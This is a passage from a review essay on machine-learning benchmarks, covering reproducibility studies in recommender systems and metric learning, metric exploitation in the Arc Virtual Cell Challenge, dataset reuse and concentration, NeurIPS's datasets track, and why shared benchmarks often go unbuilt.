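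Only one neural method, Mult-VAE, clearly beat the simple baselines, by 10 to 20%. The team then compared it with SLIM, a linear method from 2011, on Netflix film ratings. After tuning, SLIM scored 0.3745 and Mult-VAE 0.3756 on the metric both had been optimised for, though Mult-VAE kept a solid lead on another metric. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a larger follow-up, found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

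In the first study, the team tuned the baselines but kept the neural methods at their published settings, which could be seen as unfair to the neural methods. This choice is reasonable for checking the published claims, because the original papers reported those settings as the best for the same data. It doesn't show how well the neural methods could perform with further tuning.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, avoided this problem by tuning every method equally. Metric learning trains a network to turn each picture into a list of numbers so that pictures of similar things end up close together, which is useful for image search and face recognition. Methods differ mainly in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The contrastive loss, from 2006, is

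L = [d_p − m_pos]₊ + [m_neg − d_n]₊

where d_p is the distance between two pictures of the same class, d_n is the distance between two pictures of different classes, and [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The loss is zero once matching pictures are closer than m_pos and non-matching ones are further apart than m_neg.

Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 losses, plus one combination of a loss with a rule for picking the most useful training pairs. All of them used the same network, optimiser and image cropping. Each got 50 rounds of automatic tuning on the training classes only, followed by ten training runs with the best settings. The scores below are the share of test pictures whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class, in percent:

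| Loss | Year | Birds (CUB200) | Cars (Cars196) | Products (SOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

On the bird pictures, the contrastive loss had the highest score of all 14 methods. On the other two datasets, the best newer losses beat it by 3 to 4 points, well beyond the chance variation between runs. The relative improvement over 13 years was therefore about 5% at most, while many papers had claimed more than 100% over the contrastive loss. CosFace and ArcFace, which come from face recognition research, did very well, but metric-learning papers had consistently left them out of their comparisons.

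Unlike the satellite researchers, the metric learning researchers had used the same datasets for years and split them into training and test classes in the same way, but they lacked a common protocol. One widely cited 2017 paper used the network ResNet50, while its competitors had used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 scores 48.7% on the bird dataset, against GoogleNet's 41.1%. Some papers described a simple way of cropping images, but their code used a more sophisticated one that reduces overfitting. The code for a 2019 paper froze part of the network during training, which the paper didn't mention. According to a comment in that code, this added about 2 points on the bird dataset.

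The low scores for the old losses seem to come partly from a single 2016 paper. In each training step, a network processes a group of pictures called a batch. The paper's code compared only half as many pairs as there were pictures in the batch, so with 32 pictures it would use 16 of the 496 possible pairs. It also set the main parameter of the triplet loss to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later authors copied the resulting scores instead of running the old losses themselves.

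Using the same test procedure for every method can still be unfair, because the procedure may suit some methods better than others. FastAP, a loss function from 2019, was among the weakest in Musgrave and colleagues' main experiments, which used batches of 32 images. When they raised the batch size to 256 on the bird dataset, FastAP caught up with the other methods.

### Choosing settings on the test data

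Researchers normally set aside part of the training data, called a validation set, for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, so that they use the test set only for the final score. In most of the metric-learning papers, researchers had no validation set. They measured accuracy on the test set at regular intervals during training and reported the highest value.

Taking the highest of several noisy measurements inflates the result even if the model isn't improving. Suppose a network's true accuracy stays at 65% and an author measures it 20 times, with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest measurement will be about 66.9% on average. Successive checks of the same network tend to have similar errors, so the real effect is smaller, but many papers in this field claimed improvements of only a few points.

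Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found the same practice in the code of two of the seven recommenders they re-ran. One was NeuMF, which later authors often used as a baseline for their own neural methods. When the number of training passes was chosen on a validation set, NeuMF did worse than two simple baselines on the Pinterest data. On film ratings, it beat all the simple baselines but did slightly worse than SLIM.

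Another recommender, SpectralCF, looked strong because of an unusual test set. It found about 50% more of the relevant items than the best baseline on the split of film ratings that its authors published. The paper described this split as random, but popular films were far more common in the test set than a random split would produce. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made new splits by the paper's procedure and tuned SpectralCF again. Its top 20 recommendations then included 18.4% of the relevant items, compared with 29.1% for the best baseline and 18.5% for a list of the most popular films. They asked SpectralCF's authors about the original split but got no explanation.

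### Would a benchmark have prevented this?

These studies show that many claims were inflated, but not that a benchmark would have prevented the inflation, because none of them compares a field before and after it adopted one. They also cover only methods that someone could re-run. The 11 recommenders that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could not reproduce may be better or worse than the other 7.

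The three causes would need different remedies. A hidden test set makes it much harder to choose settings on the test data. A fixed protocol removes some differences in tuning, though each team can still put more work into its own method than into its rivals'. Weak baselines disappear only if someone enters a strong one, which takes expertise the benchmark's organisers may not have. McGreivy and Hakim partly blame the weak baselines in their field on numerical analysts, who tend to study the theoretical properties of solvers and seldom benchmark them. Marti and colleagues give a similar explanation for the lack of benchmarks in wireless communications.

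Even a well-kept public ranking can support exaggerated claims. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared the top 20 models in pairs on each of ten public benchmarks, checking whether the model with the better average also won on more than 60% of the tasks, whether its lead was more than negligible relative to the variation between tasks, and whether it would still lead if a fifth of the tasks were removed. In more than half of the pairs, the higher-ranked model failed at least one check.

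Two of the fields have since tried stronger forms of shared testing. McGreivy and Hakim had recommended that funders pay scientists to set challenge problems that are unsolved, verifiable, and important to the scientists themselves.

### A hidden test for dynamical systems

In a common task framework, researchers work on a shared dataset with an agreed metric, and a neutral referee scores their entries on data that only the referee has seen. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025), Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues propose such a framework for dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes over time according to physical rules. The permanent collection starts with six systems, including a double pendulum and Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow that appears in many of the articles McGreivy and Hakim reviewed.

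For each system, entrants receive tables of past measurements and send back nine tables of predictions. Sage Bionetworks, an organisation that already runs biomedical challenges, compares these with test data that only it holds. Entrants must also publish a link to their code. The basic score is

E = 100 × (1 − ‖X − X̃‖ / ‖X‖)

where X is the true data and X̃ the prediction. A perfect prediction scores 100, a table full of zeros scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative.

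The twelve scores cover short and long forecasts, noisy measurements, very little data, and physical parameters that differ from those in the training data. In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow so quickly that no method can predict the exact state far ahead, so for long forecasts the referee compares the overall pattern of large and small waves instead. Kutz and colleagues want readers to look at all the scores together, since a method that copes well with noise may do badly with little data.

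Their main argument against letting authors score themselves comes from a small experiment. They trained a network 1,000 times to fit a curve between x = 20 and x = 40, changing only the random numbers at the start, and tested each result from x = 0 to x = 50. All the networks fitted the training data about equally well, but their test error ranged from 29 to 185, with an average of about 67. An author who reported only the best run would therefore make the method look more than twice as accurate as it usually is. When the test data is hidden, authors can't see which run did best, although they could still find out by submitting many runs if the referee allowed it.

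The framework does less to prevent weak baselines. Its baseline is a table of zeros, which is about the weakest possible, so a positive score means little until someone adds good standard methods for comparison. None of the twelve scores measures running time, although speed was the main claim in the fluid-simulation articles.

### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, started a yearly competition in 2025 to predict the effects of gene perturbations. It produced new data for the competition by measuring about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells, each with one of 300 genes turned down. According to BiopharmaTrend (2025), teams could train on 150 of the perturbations. Arc used another 50 for a live ranking and the last 100 to decide the result. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions, and more than 300 made a final entry.

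Three metrics made up the score. The differential expression score measured whether a model correctly identified which genes became more or less active. The perturbation discrimination score measured whether the predicted effect of perturbing a gene was closer to the true effect than to the effects of perturbing other genes. The third metric was the mean absolute error across all roughly 18,000 genes.

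Before the deadline, participants found they could raise their scores with simple transformations of their predictions, such as increasing the variance. The newsletter article *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reported that random data transformed in this way sometimes scored higher than the top models.

The discrimination score explains part of this. It adds up the absolute differences between the predicted change p and the true change t over all genes g. If a team multiplies all its predictions by a large number c, so that every predicted change is bigger than the true one, the sum becomes

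Σ |c·p_g − t_g| = c Σ |p_g| − Σ sign(p_g)·t_g

The first term on the right is the same for every true result the prediction is compared with, so only the second term affects the ranking. That term depends on whether the model got the direction of each change right, whatever the size. When predictions are cautious and close to zero, their distance to any true result is roughly Σ |t_g|, so the closest match is always the perturbation with the weakest effect. A team could therefore score better by exaggerating its predictions.

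Mean absolute error should have penalised exaggerated predictions. But almost every model was already worse than the baseline on that metric, and the organisers had set the lowest possible score at zero, so further exaggeration did not lower the score. In *virtual cell challenge*, the participant lcmchris also describes a coding error that made the discrimination score ignore the direction of changes until the organisers corrected it.

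Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* acknowledges that the error metric had stopped influencing the ranking. It describes the effect of scaling as a property of high-dimensional geometry that "isn't a bug per se", and argues that teams still needed real biological signal to do well on differential expression. The winners' methods partly support this. The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined a deep network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data. But the runner-up designed its entry around the discrimination score, which carried about twice the weight of differential expression. The third-place team, which had published an analysis of the scaling effect, scaled its predictions accordingly.

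The organisers decided it would be unfair to change the rules midway. They added a prize for the best average rank on seven metrics among the 50 highest-scoring entries, and it went to Altos Labs, which had not finished in the top three. A regression model first described in 1970 also did well on the wider set of metrics, according to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025). It had led the main ranking for a while before finishing 15th. Arc Institute itself concluded that the models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on all metrics.

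For the second round, Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) announced a harder task and a ranking based on six metrics. Teams had to predict the effects of turning down genes in cell lines they had seen only in their unaltered state. The live ranking used three cell lines, and the final test used three others. There was no official training set, and teams could use any data they had, including private data.

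Illumina (2026), a maker of gene-sequencing machines, announced its victory in November. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, gives Illumina's score as 0.4399. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348, and the next five teams were within 0.02 of FlowState. The five best teams started from real measurements of the same perturbations in other cells and adjusted them to the new cells, much like the linear model that had won in the tests by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues. Such measurements were easy to find, since public data from one other cell line already covered 277 of the 300 genes. The third-placed team used a large foundation model, but combined its output with earlier experiments and corrected the result statistically.

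According to DeepTech深科技's summary of the organisers' own analysis, the leading models mostly reproduced what different cells have in common. For the same gene, the top ten models' predictions for different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with only 0.55 for the real responses. The models also predicted far too many affected genes. On the cell lines for the live ranking, a typical perturbation significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. A model could therefore win on six metrics and still overestimate the number of affected genes, which biologists care about, by a factor of more than ten.

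Small differences in rank meant little here too. Two ways of turning the same average prediction into individual cells could differ by 0.004 in score, twice the gap between third and fourth place. The order of the top 20 teams also changed noticeably between the live ranking and the final test, and FlowState rose from fifth to second.

Illumina's lead of 0.105 is much too large to be an accident of that kind, but the ranking doesn't show what caused it. The company had its own atlas of perturbation experiments in more than 200 cell lines and a statistical method for deciding which experiments to trust. FlowState had neither the atlas nor a laboratory, and spent much of its effort making 222 published datasets comparable. Someone would have to run both teams' methods on the same data to tell how much of the lead came from Illumina's data and how much from its method.

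## Publication records: what reviewers and authors do with and without benchmarks

Authors in an area without an accepted test still have to convince reviewers. Some build a new test, and others borrow one from a neighbouring area or defend the method in some other way. Published papers show which option authors choose, but they show much less about which option gets a paper accepted, because rejected papers are missing from the record.

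### Borrowing tests from other areas

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) traced how datasets move between research communities. They used Papers with Code, a website run by researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory that linked papers to their code, datasets and results. Anyone could add a result, and the site's software also searched new preprints for uses of each dataset. In June 2021 the team collected records of 4,384 datasets and 60,647 associated papers.

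They treated each task on the site, such as sentiment analysis or face recognition, as a community. For each dataset, they compared the task its creators had in mind with the tasks of the papers that later used it. ImageNet, for example, began as a test of recognising and locating objects, but researchers now also use it to test models that generate images. The site's records were noisy because a paper could count as using a dataset merely by mentioning its name several times, so they dropped every link where the paper and the dataset had no task in common. They also dropped datasets that only their creators had used, and kept only tasks with more than 34 papers, which left 133 tasks.

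For each task they calculated two shares:

adoption = papers using borrowed datasets / (papers using borrowed datasets + papers using the task's own datasets)

creation = datasets made for the task / (datasets made for the task + borrowed datasets)

The medians, in percent, were:

| Area | Adoption | Creation |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8 | 62.5 |
| Computer vision | 71.9 | 53.3 |
| Methodology (e.g. transfer learning) | 74.1 | 52.6 |
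| Natural language processing | 27.4 | 76.0 |

A typical research community makes most of its datasets itself, but most of its papers use datasets borrowed from other tasks. For example, if a task had five datasets of its own and three borrowed ones, and 42 papers used the first group while 58 used the second, each borrowed dataset would be used in about 19 papers and each of the others in about 8. Image generation was an extreme case, since only 7.49% of its papers used a dataset made for generating images.

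Borrowing a dataset can be reasonable. Some researchers add new labels to fit the new task, while others use the dataset unchanged, and the records don't distinguish between the two. In an AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Bernard Koch suggests that an author may know of a more suitable dataset but choose a famous one to make the paper look legitimate. That is plausible, but the counts don't measure motives, and researchers may also borrow because good datasets are expensive to make.

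The study provides little evidence about areas with no test at all. A task enters the data only if papers on it use datasets that someone has listed, and the team excluded the smallest tasks. The study therefore covers communities that have some kind of test, even if it fits their work poorly. A field like academic wireless communications would barely appear in the data.

### Concentration on a few datasets

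Koch and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which Corley and colleagues later applied to satellite models, to measure how unevenly each community spread its work over datasets. Because the coefficient comes out too low when there are few datasets, they multiplied it by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of datasets. (In the earlier example with five benchmarks, this raises it from 0.4 to 0.5.) The median task's coefficient reached 0.60 in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The trend was weaker for language tasks, where even its direction varied somewhat with the choice of statistical model.

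Koch told AIhub that communities were using fewer and fewer datasets over time. The coefficient alone can't show this. Suppose a community uses ten datasets ten times each, which gives a coefficient of 0. If ten new datasets then appear and each is used once, the corrected coefficient jumps to 0.43, even though nobody has abandoned the old ones. Something like this may well have happened, since the communities made many new datasets and rarely used them. Either way, making another dataset is not enough to give a field a shared test.

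The satellite papers had a coefficient of 0.51, lower than that of the median task in 2020. This is consistent with a fragmented field, though the two teams filtered their data differently.

The popular datasets also come from very few places. Koch and colleagues could trace 43,140 dataset uses to the institution that created the dataset, and twelve of roughly 400 institutions accounted for more than half of those uses. Most of the twelve ranked so high because of one or two datasets. This makes a community dependent on a few owners. Face recognition researchers relied on eight main datasets, but the owners of MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M have since withdrawn theirs, the latter after a controversy about privacy. A newcomer can no longer properly test a new method on data that many older papers used.

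Meta closed Papers with Code in July 2025. Hugging Face then launched a partial successor, Trending Papers, which lists popular new papers with links to their code, but at launch it did not continue the old site's ranking tables. Anyone who wants to repeat the 2021 count for recent years will need another source. For language models, the collection by Batzner and colleagues could serve as a partial source.

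### Did benchmarks narrow the field?

If benchmarks influence what researchers publish, they may also influence which methods survive. Koch and Peterson argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) that benchmarks helped AI research progress quickly but also reduced it to a single approach, building ever larger neural networks. They call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing one crop.

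Their evidence comes mostly from interviews, but they also analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. They searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords related to five approaches to AI. They then used a statistical method called LiteRate to estimate how fast new papers on each approach were appearing and to identify when that rate changed significantly.

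Research on neural networks took off in 2013, while output on the other approaches stayed roughly flat. Because the total number of papers was growing exponentially, the other approaches' share shrank. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, summarises the finding by saying that the older methods "have rapidly faded away". That fairly describes their share, but researchers kept publishing on them at about the same rate as before.

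One argument for benchmarks is that they settle disputes quickly. In the early decades of AI, rival schools could not agree on what counted as success, so none could win. Shared contests, which Koch and Peterson trace to speech recognition in the 1980s, gave them a number to compare. The best-known case is the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate more than 10 percentage points below that of any competitor. Neural networks had been out of favour for years, and Andrew Gordon Wilson, a researcher interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks that without such a result, stigma might have delayed their acceptance by many more years.

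Benchmarks also make researchers cautious. If a paper's importance depends on achieving the highest accuracy, the safest project is to improve the best existing method slightly. Qualities other than accuracy also get less attention. Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method could impress readers by learning from very little data. Koch and Peterson report that tables of final accuracy have largely replaced these plots.

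The timing fits this half of the argument poorly. By their own account, the benchmark era began in 1987, and for the next 25 years decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks all remained competitive, each with its period in fashion. The field narrowed only when far more computing power and larger datasets became available. Around 2007, Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics processors could greatly speed up the training of neural networks. ImageNet then supplied 1.3 million labelled images. AlexNet had almost the same design as a network from 1989, but with 60 million parameters instead of 10,000. Other kinds of model could not make comparable use of the new processors or the extra data.

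Koch and Peterson describe all of this and add a further cause, the growing influence of large technology companies. They estimate that Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI in 2022, compared with just over $6 billion by the US government. In their view, companies prefer to add data and computing power because the improvement is predictable, while a search for new ideas may yield nothing. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, another version of the argument, describes benchmarks and deep learning as reinforcing each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which large networks were best at, and the networks were so opaque that researchers had few other ways to judge them.

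This account is reasonable, but the publication counts can't confirm the part about benchmarks. They begin in 1993, six years after the first contest, so they include no period before benchmarks. They also include no comparison group, such as a field that got the new hardware without a shared test. A simpler explanation would produce the same curves if researchers switched to neural networks because they started to work much better than the alternatives. Koch and Peterson's claim would be stronger if they showed that researchers dropped promising alternatives because those scored badly on benchmarks at first.

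The absence of a benchmark doesn't guarantee a healthy variety of methods either. Pruning researchers continued to pursue dozens of methods, as Blalock and colleagues found, but mostly because nobody had compared them.

### What reviewers reward

According to Koch and Peterson, a state-of-the-art score gradually became necessary for acceptance at the major machine-learning conferences. Oh found that the share of accepted papers mentioning the state of the art in their abstracts was often above 30% at major AI conferences from 2021 to 2025. That is a large share, but most accepted papers did not claim a record in the abstract. Some of them will have reported one in their tables, while some of the papers that mentioned the state of the art may only have been referring to other people's methods. More importantly, Oh counted only accepted papers, so the figures don't show whether mentioning the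 state of the art helped a paper get accepted. Rejected papers may have mentioned it just as often.

Vanschoren and Yeung write in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* that state-of-the-art results on well-known datasets help papers get accepted, and that evaluations on lesser-known, real-world datasets are often harder to publish. As organisers of one of the largest machine-learning conferences, they see far more of the review process than most authors do, but they give no acceptance rates to support this judgement.

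The official instructions to reviewers are less demanding. NeurIPS asks them to judge quality, clarity, significance and originality. One question under significance is whether a paper addresses a difficult task better than earlier work, but the reviewing guidelines for NeurIPS's datasets track also allow new insights into existing methods to count as original. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main conferences on language processing, warns reviewers against rejecting a paper just because its results don't beat the state of the art, presumably because some reviewers do this.

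None of this evidence isolates the effect of a missing benchmark on acceptance. Measuring that effect would require comparing accepted and rejected papers of similar quality from areas with and without a shared test, or tracking one area's acceptance rate before and after it gained a benchmark. Public reviews would help only partly. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but it releases those of rejected papers only if their authors agree, so many of the most useful cases stay private.

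### A track for datasets and benchmarks

NeurIPS set up a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021 because it was publishing few papers on either. Vanschoren and Yeung counted fewer than five accepted papers a year that proposed new datasets, and about ten that systematically compared algorithms on many datasets. They partly blamed reviewing rules designed for papers about algorithms. For example, NeurIPS normally hides authors' names from reviewers, but a dataset often sits on a website that identifies its makers. Reviewers of a dataset also need to check how the makers collected the data and whether it will remain available. The new track let reviewers see authors' names and required authors to document both.

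*Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) reports that the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track accepted 174 of 484 submissions (36%) in its first year. In its second year it accepted a similar share, 163 of 447 (NeurIPS, 2022), and since then its papers have also appeared in the main conference proceedings. Submissions rose to 987 in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). The track also became more selective, accepting 25.3% of submissions (about 460 papers) in 2024, almost the same rate as the main conference.

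A researcher who builds a missing benchmark therefore has a prestigious place to publish it, which was much less true in 2020. Publication doesn't ensure that anyone else will use the benchmark. NeurIPS reported in a later review of the track that 84% of the papers accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets as part of their benchmark or evaluation work. Rewarding new benchmarks could add to the kind of fragmentation seen in satellite imaging, though submission counts can't show whether it has. Koch and colleagues praised the track when it began, but doubted that encouraging people to make datasets would be enough to diversify the ones in use. They wanted funders to pay less wealthy institutions to create good datasets.

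The track's chairs have found benchmarks hard to judge. A dataset is seldom wrong in the way a proof or an algorithm can be, and its value is a matter of opinion. NeurIPS notes that a dataset that fills a gap in a small research area might be worth as much as one for a famous problem. Reviewers' scores tend to be high and close together, so the chairs could not rely on average scores. In 2025 they asked senior colleagues to rank the papers they oversaw and to explain the merits of any that scored below the track's average of 4.25.

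NeurIPS also ran a survey that year, which 851 authors and 155 reviewers answered. Among the authors, 58% agreed that new rules on hosting and documenting data had made reviews fairer or more thorough, while 25% said that review quality needed to improve. Some of that 25% complained that reviewers cared more about new methods than about real-world impact, much the same problem that the track was meant to solve. Among the reviewers, 11% had judged papers without looking directly at the datasets. The reviewers who answered were only about 6% of the track's 2,680, and the more conscientious ones may have been more likely to respond.

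In 2026 the track was renamed Evaluations & Datasets. NeurIPS (2026) says it made the change because scientific disagreements often come down to how researchers evaluate their models, so evaluation deserves study in its own right. The track still accepts new benchmarks, but it also invites audits of old ones, replications and negative results. A submission need not "beat a baseline". Researchers who submit a dataset must explain which claims it can support and under what assumptions, so a large collection of data with no stated problem no longer qualifies.

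The rules of the 2026 call for papers are stricter than the original ones in some respects:

- Reviewers no longer see the authors' names, unless a dataset can't be made anonymous for scientific or ethical reasons.
- Authors must put the data on a site that will keep it available, with a machine-readable description in a format called Croissant.
- If the main contribution is reusable software, such as a benchmark suite, the authors must submit working code with the paper.

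Under the reviewing guidelines, reviewers should check whether another team could run a benchmark from its description in the paper. Corley and colleagues found that the satellite papers often lacked that level of detail.

These changes help people who build or examine tests, but they do much less for someone who invents a method in an area without any, because such a paper would normally go to the main conference.

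### The 2026 debate over state-of-the-art claims

Two position papers at ICML, another large machine-learning conference, proposed different ways to reduce the influence of rankings in 2026.

Oh wants to keep benchmarks but have authors claim less. Suppose model A scores 10 points higher than model B on one task and 1 point lower on each of four others. A takes first place because its average is 1.2 points higher, even though it lost four of the five tasks and B would lead without the first task. Oh would let the authors say that A has the best average on this benchmark, but not that it is the better model in general.

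Adding more tasks did not solve this on one version of MMLU, where the share of doubtful comparisons stayed about the same whether Oh used 7 of the subjects or all 57. Doubtful comparisons were most common among the ten highest-ranked models. This is partly unavoidable because the best models tend to have similar scores, but most claims to be the state of the art come from this group. Oh argues that individual authors have little reason to tone down their claims while competitors don't, so conferences should set the standard. Authors already have the scores needed for the calculations.

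Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, objects to the emphasis on scores. He argues that a paper should be about an idea, meaning a claim about how or why a learning system behaves as it does. In his view, the author should work out what visible pattern, or "signature", the idea predicts in a realistic model, and then design an experiment to look for it.

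One of his examples comes from the theory of very wide neural networks. In the limit of infinite width, a network behaves during training like a much simpler linear approximation of itself. If this limit is a useful guide to real networks, they should follow the approximation closely early in training and then drift away from it, and wider networks should follow it more closely. Researchers tested this by training real networks of different widths alongside their approximations. The experiment could have contradicted the idea, and it didn't require anyone to top a ranking.

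He advises reviewers to check that an idea is specific enough to be wrong, and not to reject a paper mainly because it lacks state-of-the-art results. He also asks them not to demand large experiments when the main contribution is conceptual. Part of his concern is fairness, since a small university group can test a sharp prediction on a modest model but can't compete with a company on scale. But he doesn't measure how often reviewers reject good ideas for lack of state-of-the-art results, and his examples all became well known under the present system.

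The two proposals are compatible, because Oh addresses what authors say about a ranking and Diaz-Rodriguez addresses whether they need one. Diaz-Rodriguez's proposal is more useful in areas without benchmarks. Oh's checks need scores for both models on the same set of tasks, which a fragmented field lacks, while an author can test a prediction about one model without any shared dataset.

But an author who designs the experiment also chooses the model, the data and the pattern that counts as success. The weak baselines that McGreivy and Hakim found in fluid simulation show what can happen when authors have that much freedom. Max Welling, another of the researchers in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, argues for shared tests on these grounds, saying that solid benchmarking keeps researchers honest. Diaz-Rodriguez asks for negative controls, conditions in which the idea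 predicts that the pattern should disappear. These make it harder to see a pattern that isn't there, but an engineer choosing between two working methods still needs results from both on the same test.

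## Interviews and cost evidence: why missing benchmarks go unbuilt

Most of the benefit of a shared test goes to people who didn't build it. Suppose a group spends 12 person-months on a benchmark for its field, collecting data, getting experts to label it, writing the scoring software and answering users' questions. Each of the 200 groups in the field, including the builders, then saves half a person-month because it no longer has to make its own test data or re-implement so many rival methods. The field saves 100 person-months in total, but the builders save only half a person-month for their 12 person-months of work.

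In general, suppose a benchmark takes c months to build and saves each of n groups b months. The field gains overall if nb > c, which in the example requires only 25 groups. The builders gain only if b + r > c, where r is the value to them, in months, of any reward, such as a publication, a grant or a better job. In the example, the reward would have to be worth more than 11.5 months.

If all 200 groups shared the work equally, each would contribute 0.06 months, a little over one working day. But a group that contributed nothing would get the same benchmark, so each group does best to let the others build it. Builders also can't be sure that anyone will use their work. With a one-in-five chance of adoption, the expected saving is 20 person-months, which is still more than the benchmark takes to build, but a funder would have to accept that four in five such projects fail.

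Yet people build benchmarks all the time, as the hundreds in satellite imaging and the growth of the NeurIPS track show. They probably do so because the main reward, a publication, comes before anyone else has used the benchmark and doesn't depend on how many groups later use it. After publication, they have much less reason to correct errors in the data, run a hidden test set or persuade rivals to adopt the benchmark. This may be one reason so many benchmarks have few users, although differences in what researchers need could also explain it.

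### The low status of data work

The best-known interviews on the subject support the idea that researchers get little credit for this work. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who build AI systems in India, East and West Africa, and the United States. The team focused on uses where mistakes can do serious harm, such as detecting cancer, catching poachers and deciding who gets a loan. Good data matters more than usual in such work, but the team describes data as the "most under-valued and de-glamorised aspect of AI".

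Sambasivan and colleagues call the result a data cascade. A problem in the data goes unnoticed at first, causes other problems, and finally damages the system long after anyone could have fixed it easily. The researchers report that about 49 of the 53 people they interviewed (92%) had experienced one, and they think most teams could have avoided many of these cascades.

The interviews are only indirect evidence about benchmarks, because most of the interviewees were building systems for use, and 53 interviews can't show how common an attitude is across a profession. But the interviews probably understate the problem for benchmarks. A team that cleans up its own training data at least gets a better product, while cleaning up a public test set helps the team's competitors as much as the team itself.

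Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, report the same low status from their reading of the literature, where data work often counts as an "engineering exercise". This is partly because dataset makers lose credit for their work. Many datasets have no permanent identifier and exist only on a code-sharing site or a researcher's home page, and researchers refer to them inconsistently, by name, description or related paper. Nobody can then reliably count how often others have used a dataset, so its makers have little to show a funder or a hiring committee. Longjohn and colleagues want repositories to issue identifiers and ready-made citations. They curate repositories themselves, so they have experience of the problem but also an interest in this solution.

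Errors in a benchmark can last for decades when nobody is responsible for maintaining it. One widely used dataset, from 1994, describes customers of a German bank, and the task is to predict who is a good credit risk. Its documentation mixed up or misdescribed the categories of eight variables. For example, the code listed as "owns a home" meant "rents". The statistician Ulrike Grömping tracked down the original papers and donated a corrected version in 2019. Wrong category names don't change a classifier's accuracy, since the codes stay the same, but they can invalidate conclusions about whom the classifier treats unfairly. Several public versions of Iris, a famous set of measurements of 150 flowers, contained different numbers, so published scores on it may not be comparable.

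### Data that nobody can release

Some benchmarks would be hard to build even if their builders got full credit, so the low status of benchmark work can't explain every missing benchmark. Privacy is one of the main obstacles.

Removing patients' names from hospital records protects patients much less than it seems to. In the 1990s, Massachusetts released records of state employees' hospital visits with the names removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20, matched it to the hospital records by birth date, sex and postal code, and found the records of the state's governor.

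Privacy problems also stopped a successor to the most famous benchmark in recommender systems. Netflix had replaced its subscribers' names with numbers before it released about 100 million film ratings for its 2006 contest. *Datasets* recounts that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov still identified some of the subscribers, by matching their ratings with ones the subscribers had posted under their own names on the film website IMDb. Subscribers sued, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry, and Netflix cancelled a second contest it had already announced, even though the first had attracted 44,014 entries from 5,169 teams.

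Better anonymisation can reduce the risk but can't remove it. Computer scientists have proved that no method can give everyone in a dataset a rigorous guarantee of privacy and keep the data useful for every purpose. The more questions researchers can answer accurately from a dataset, the more can be learned about the people in it.

Builders can get around this by asking experts to write realistic but fictional patient files, though these may leave out what makes real files difficult. A referee can also keep the real records and run the entrants' models on them, much as Sage Bionetworks keeps the test data for dynamical systems. This is safer for patients, but researchers can't look at the cases their model got wrong, and they still need training data. Some hospitals release records to researchers who accept strict conditions, and several benchmarks use such data.

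Companies also have reason to keep their data to themselves because it often gives them an advantage over competitors. Speech recognition had one of the first benchmarks, but *Datasets* notes that no major open benchmark now supports training models as good as those of Amazon, Apple, Google or Microsoft, which rely on proprietary data.

Many people want to know how well AI systems can do AI research, but a realistic benchmark for this is hard to build. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), the research that matters most happens inside a few companies that outsiders can't observe, so it is hard to tell whether a test resembles it. A realistic test would also need a lot of computing power for every model tested, which is expensive at some scales and infeasible at others.

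### Experts and small languages

Labels used to be fairly easy to get. About 49,000 people in 167 countries labelled the pictures in ImageNet through an online marketplace for small jobs, and almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a dog. Today's models are good enough that, for many tasks, only an experienced professional can judge their answers.

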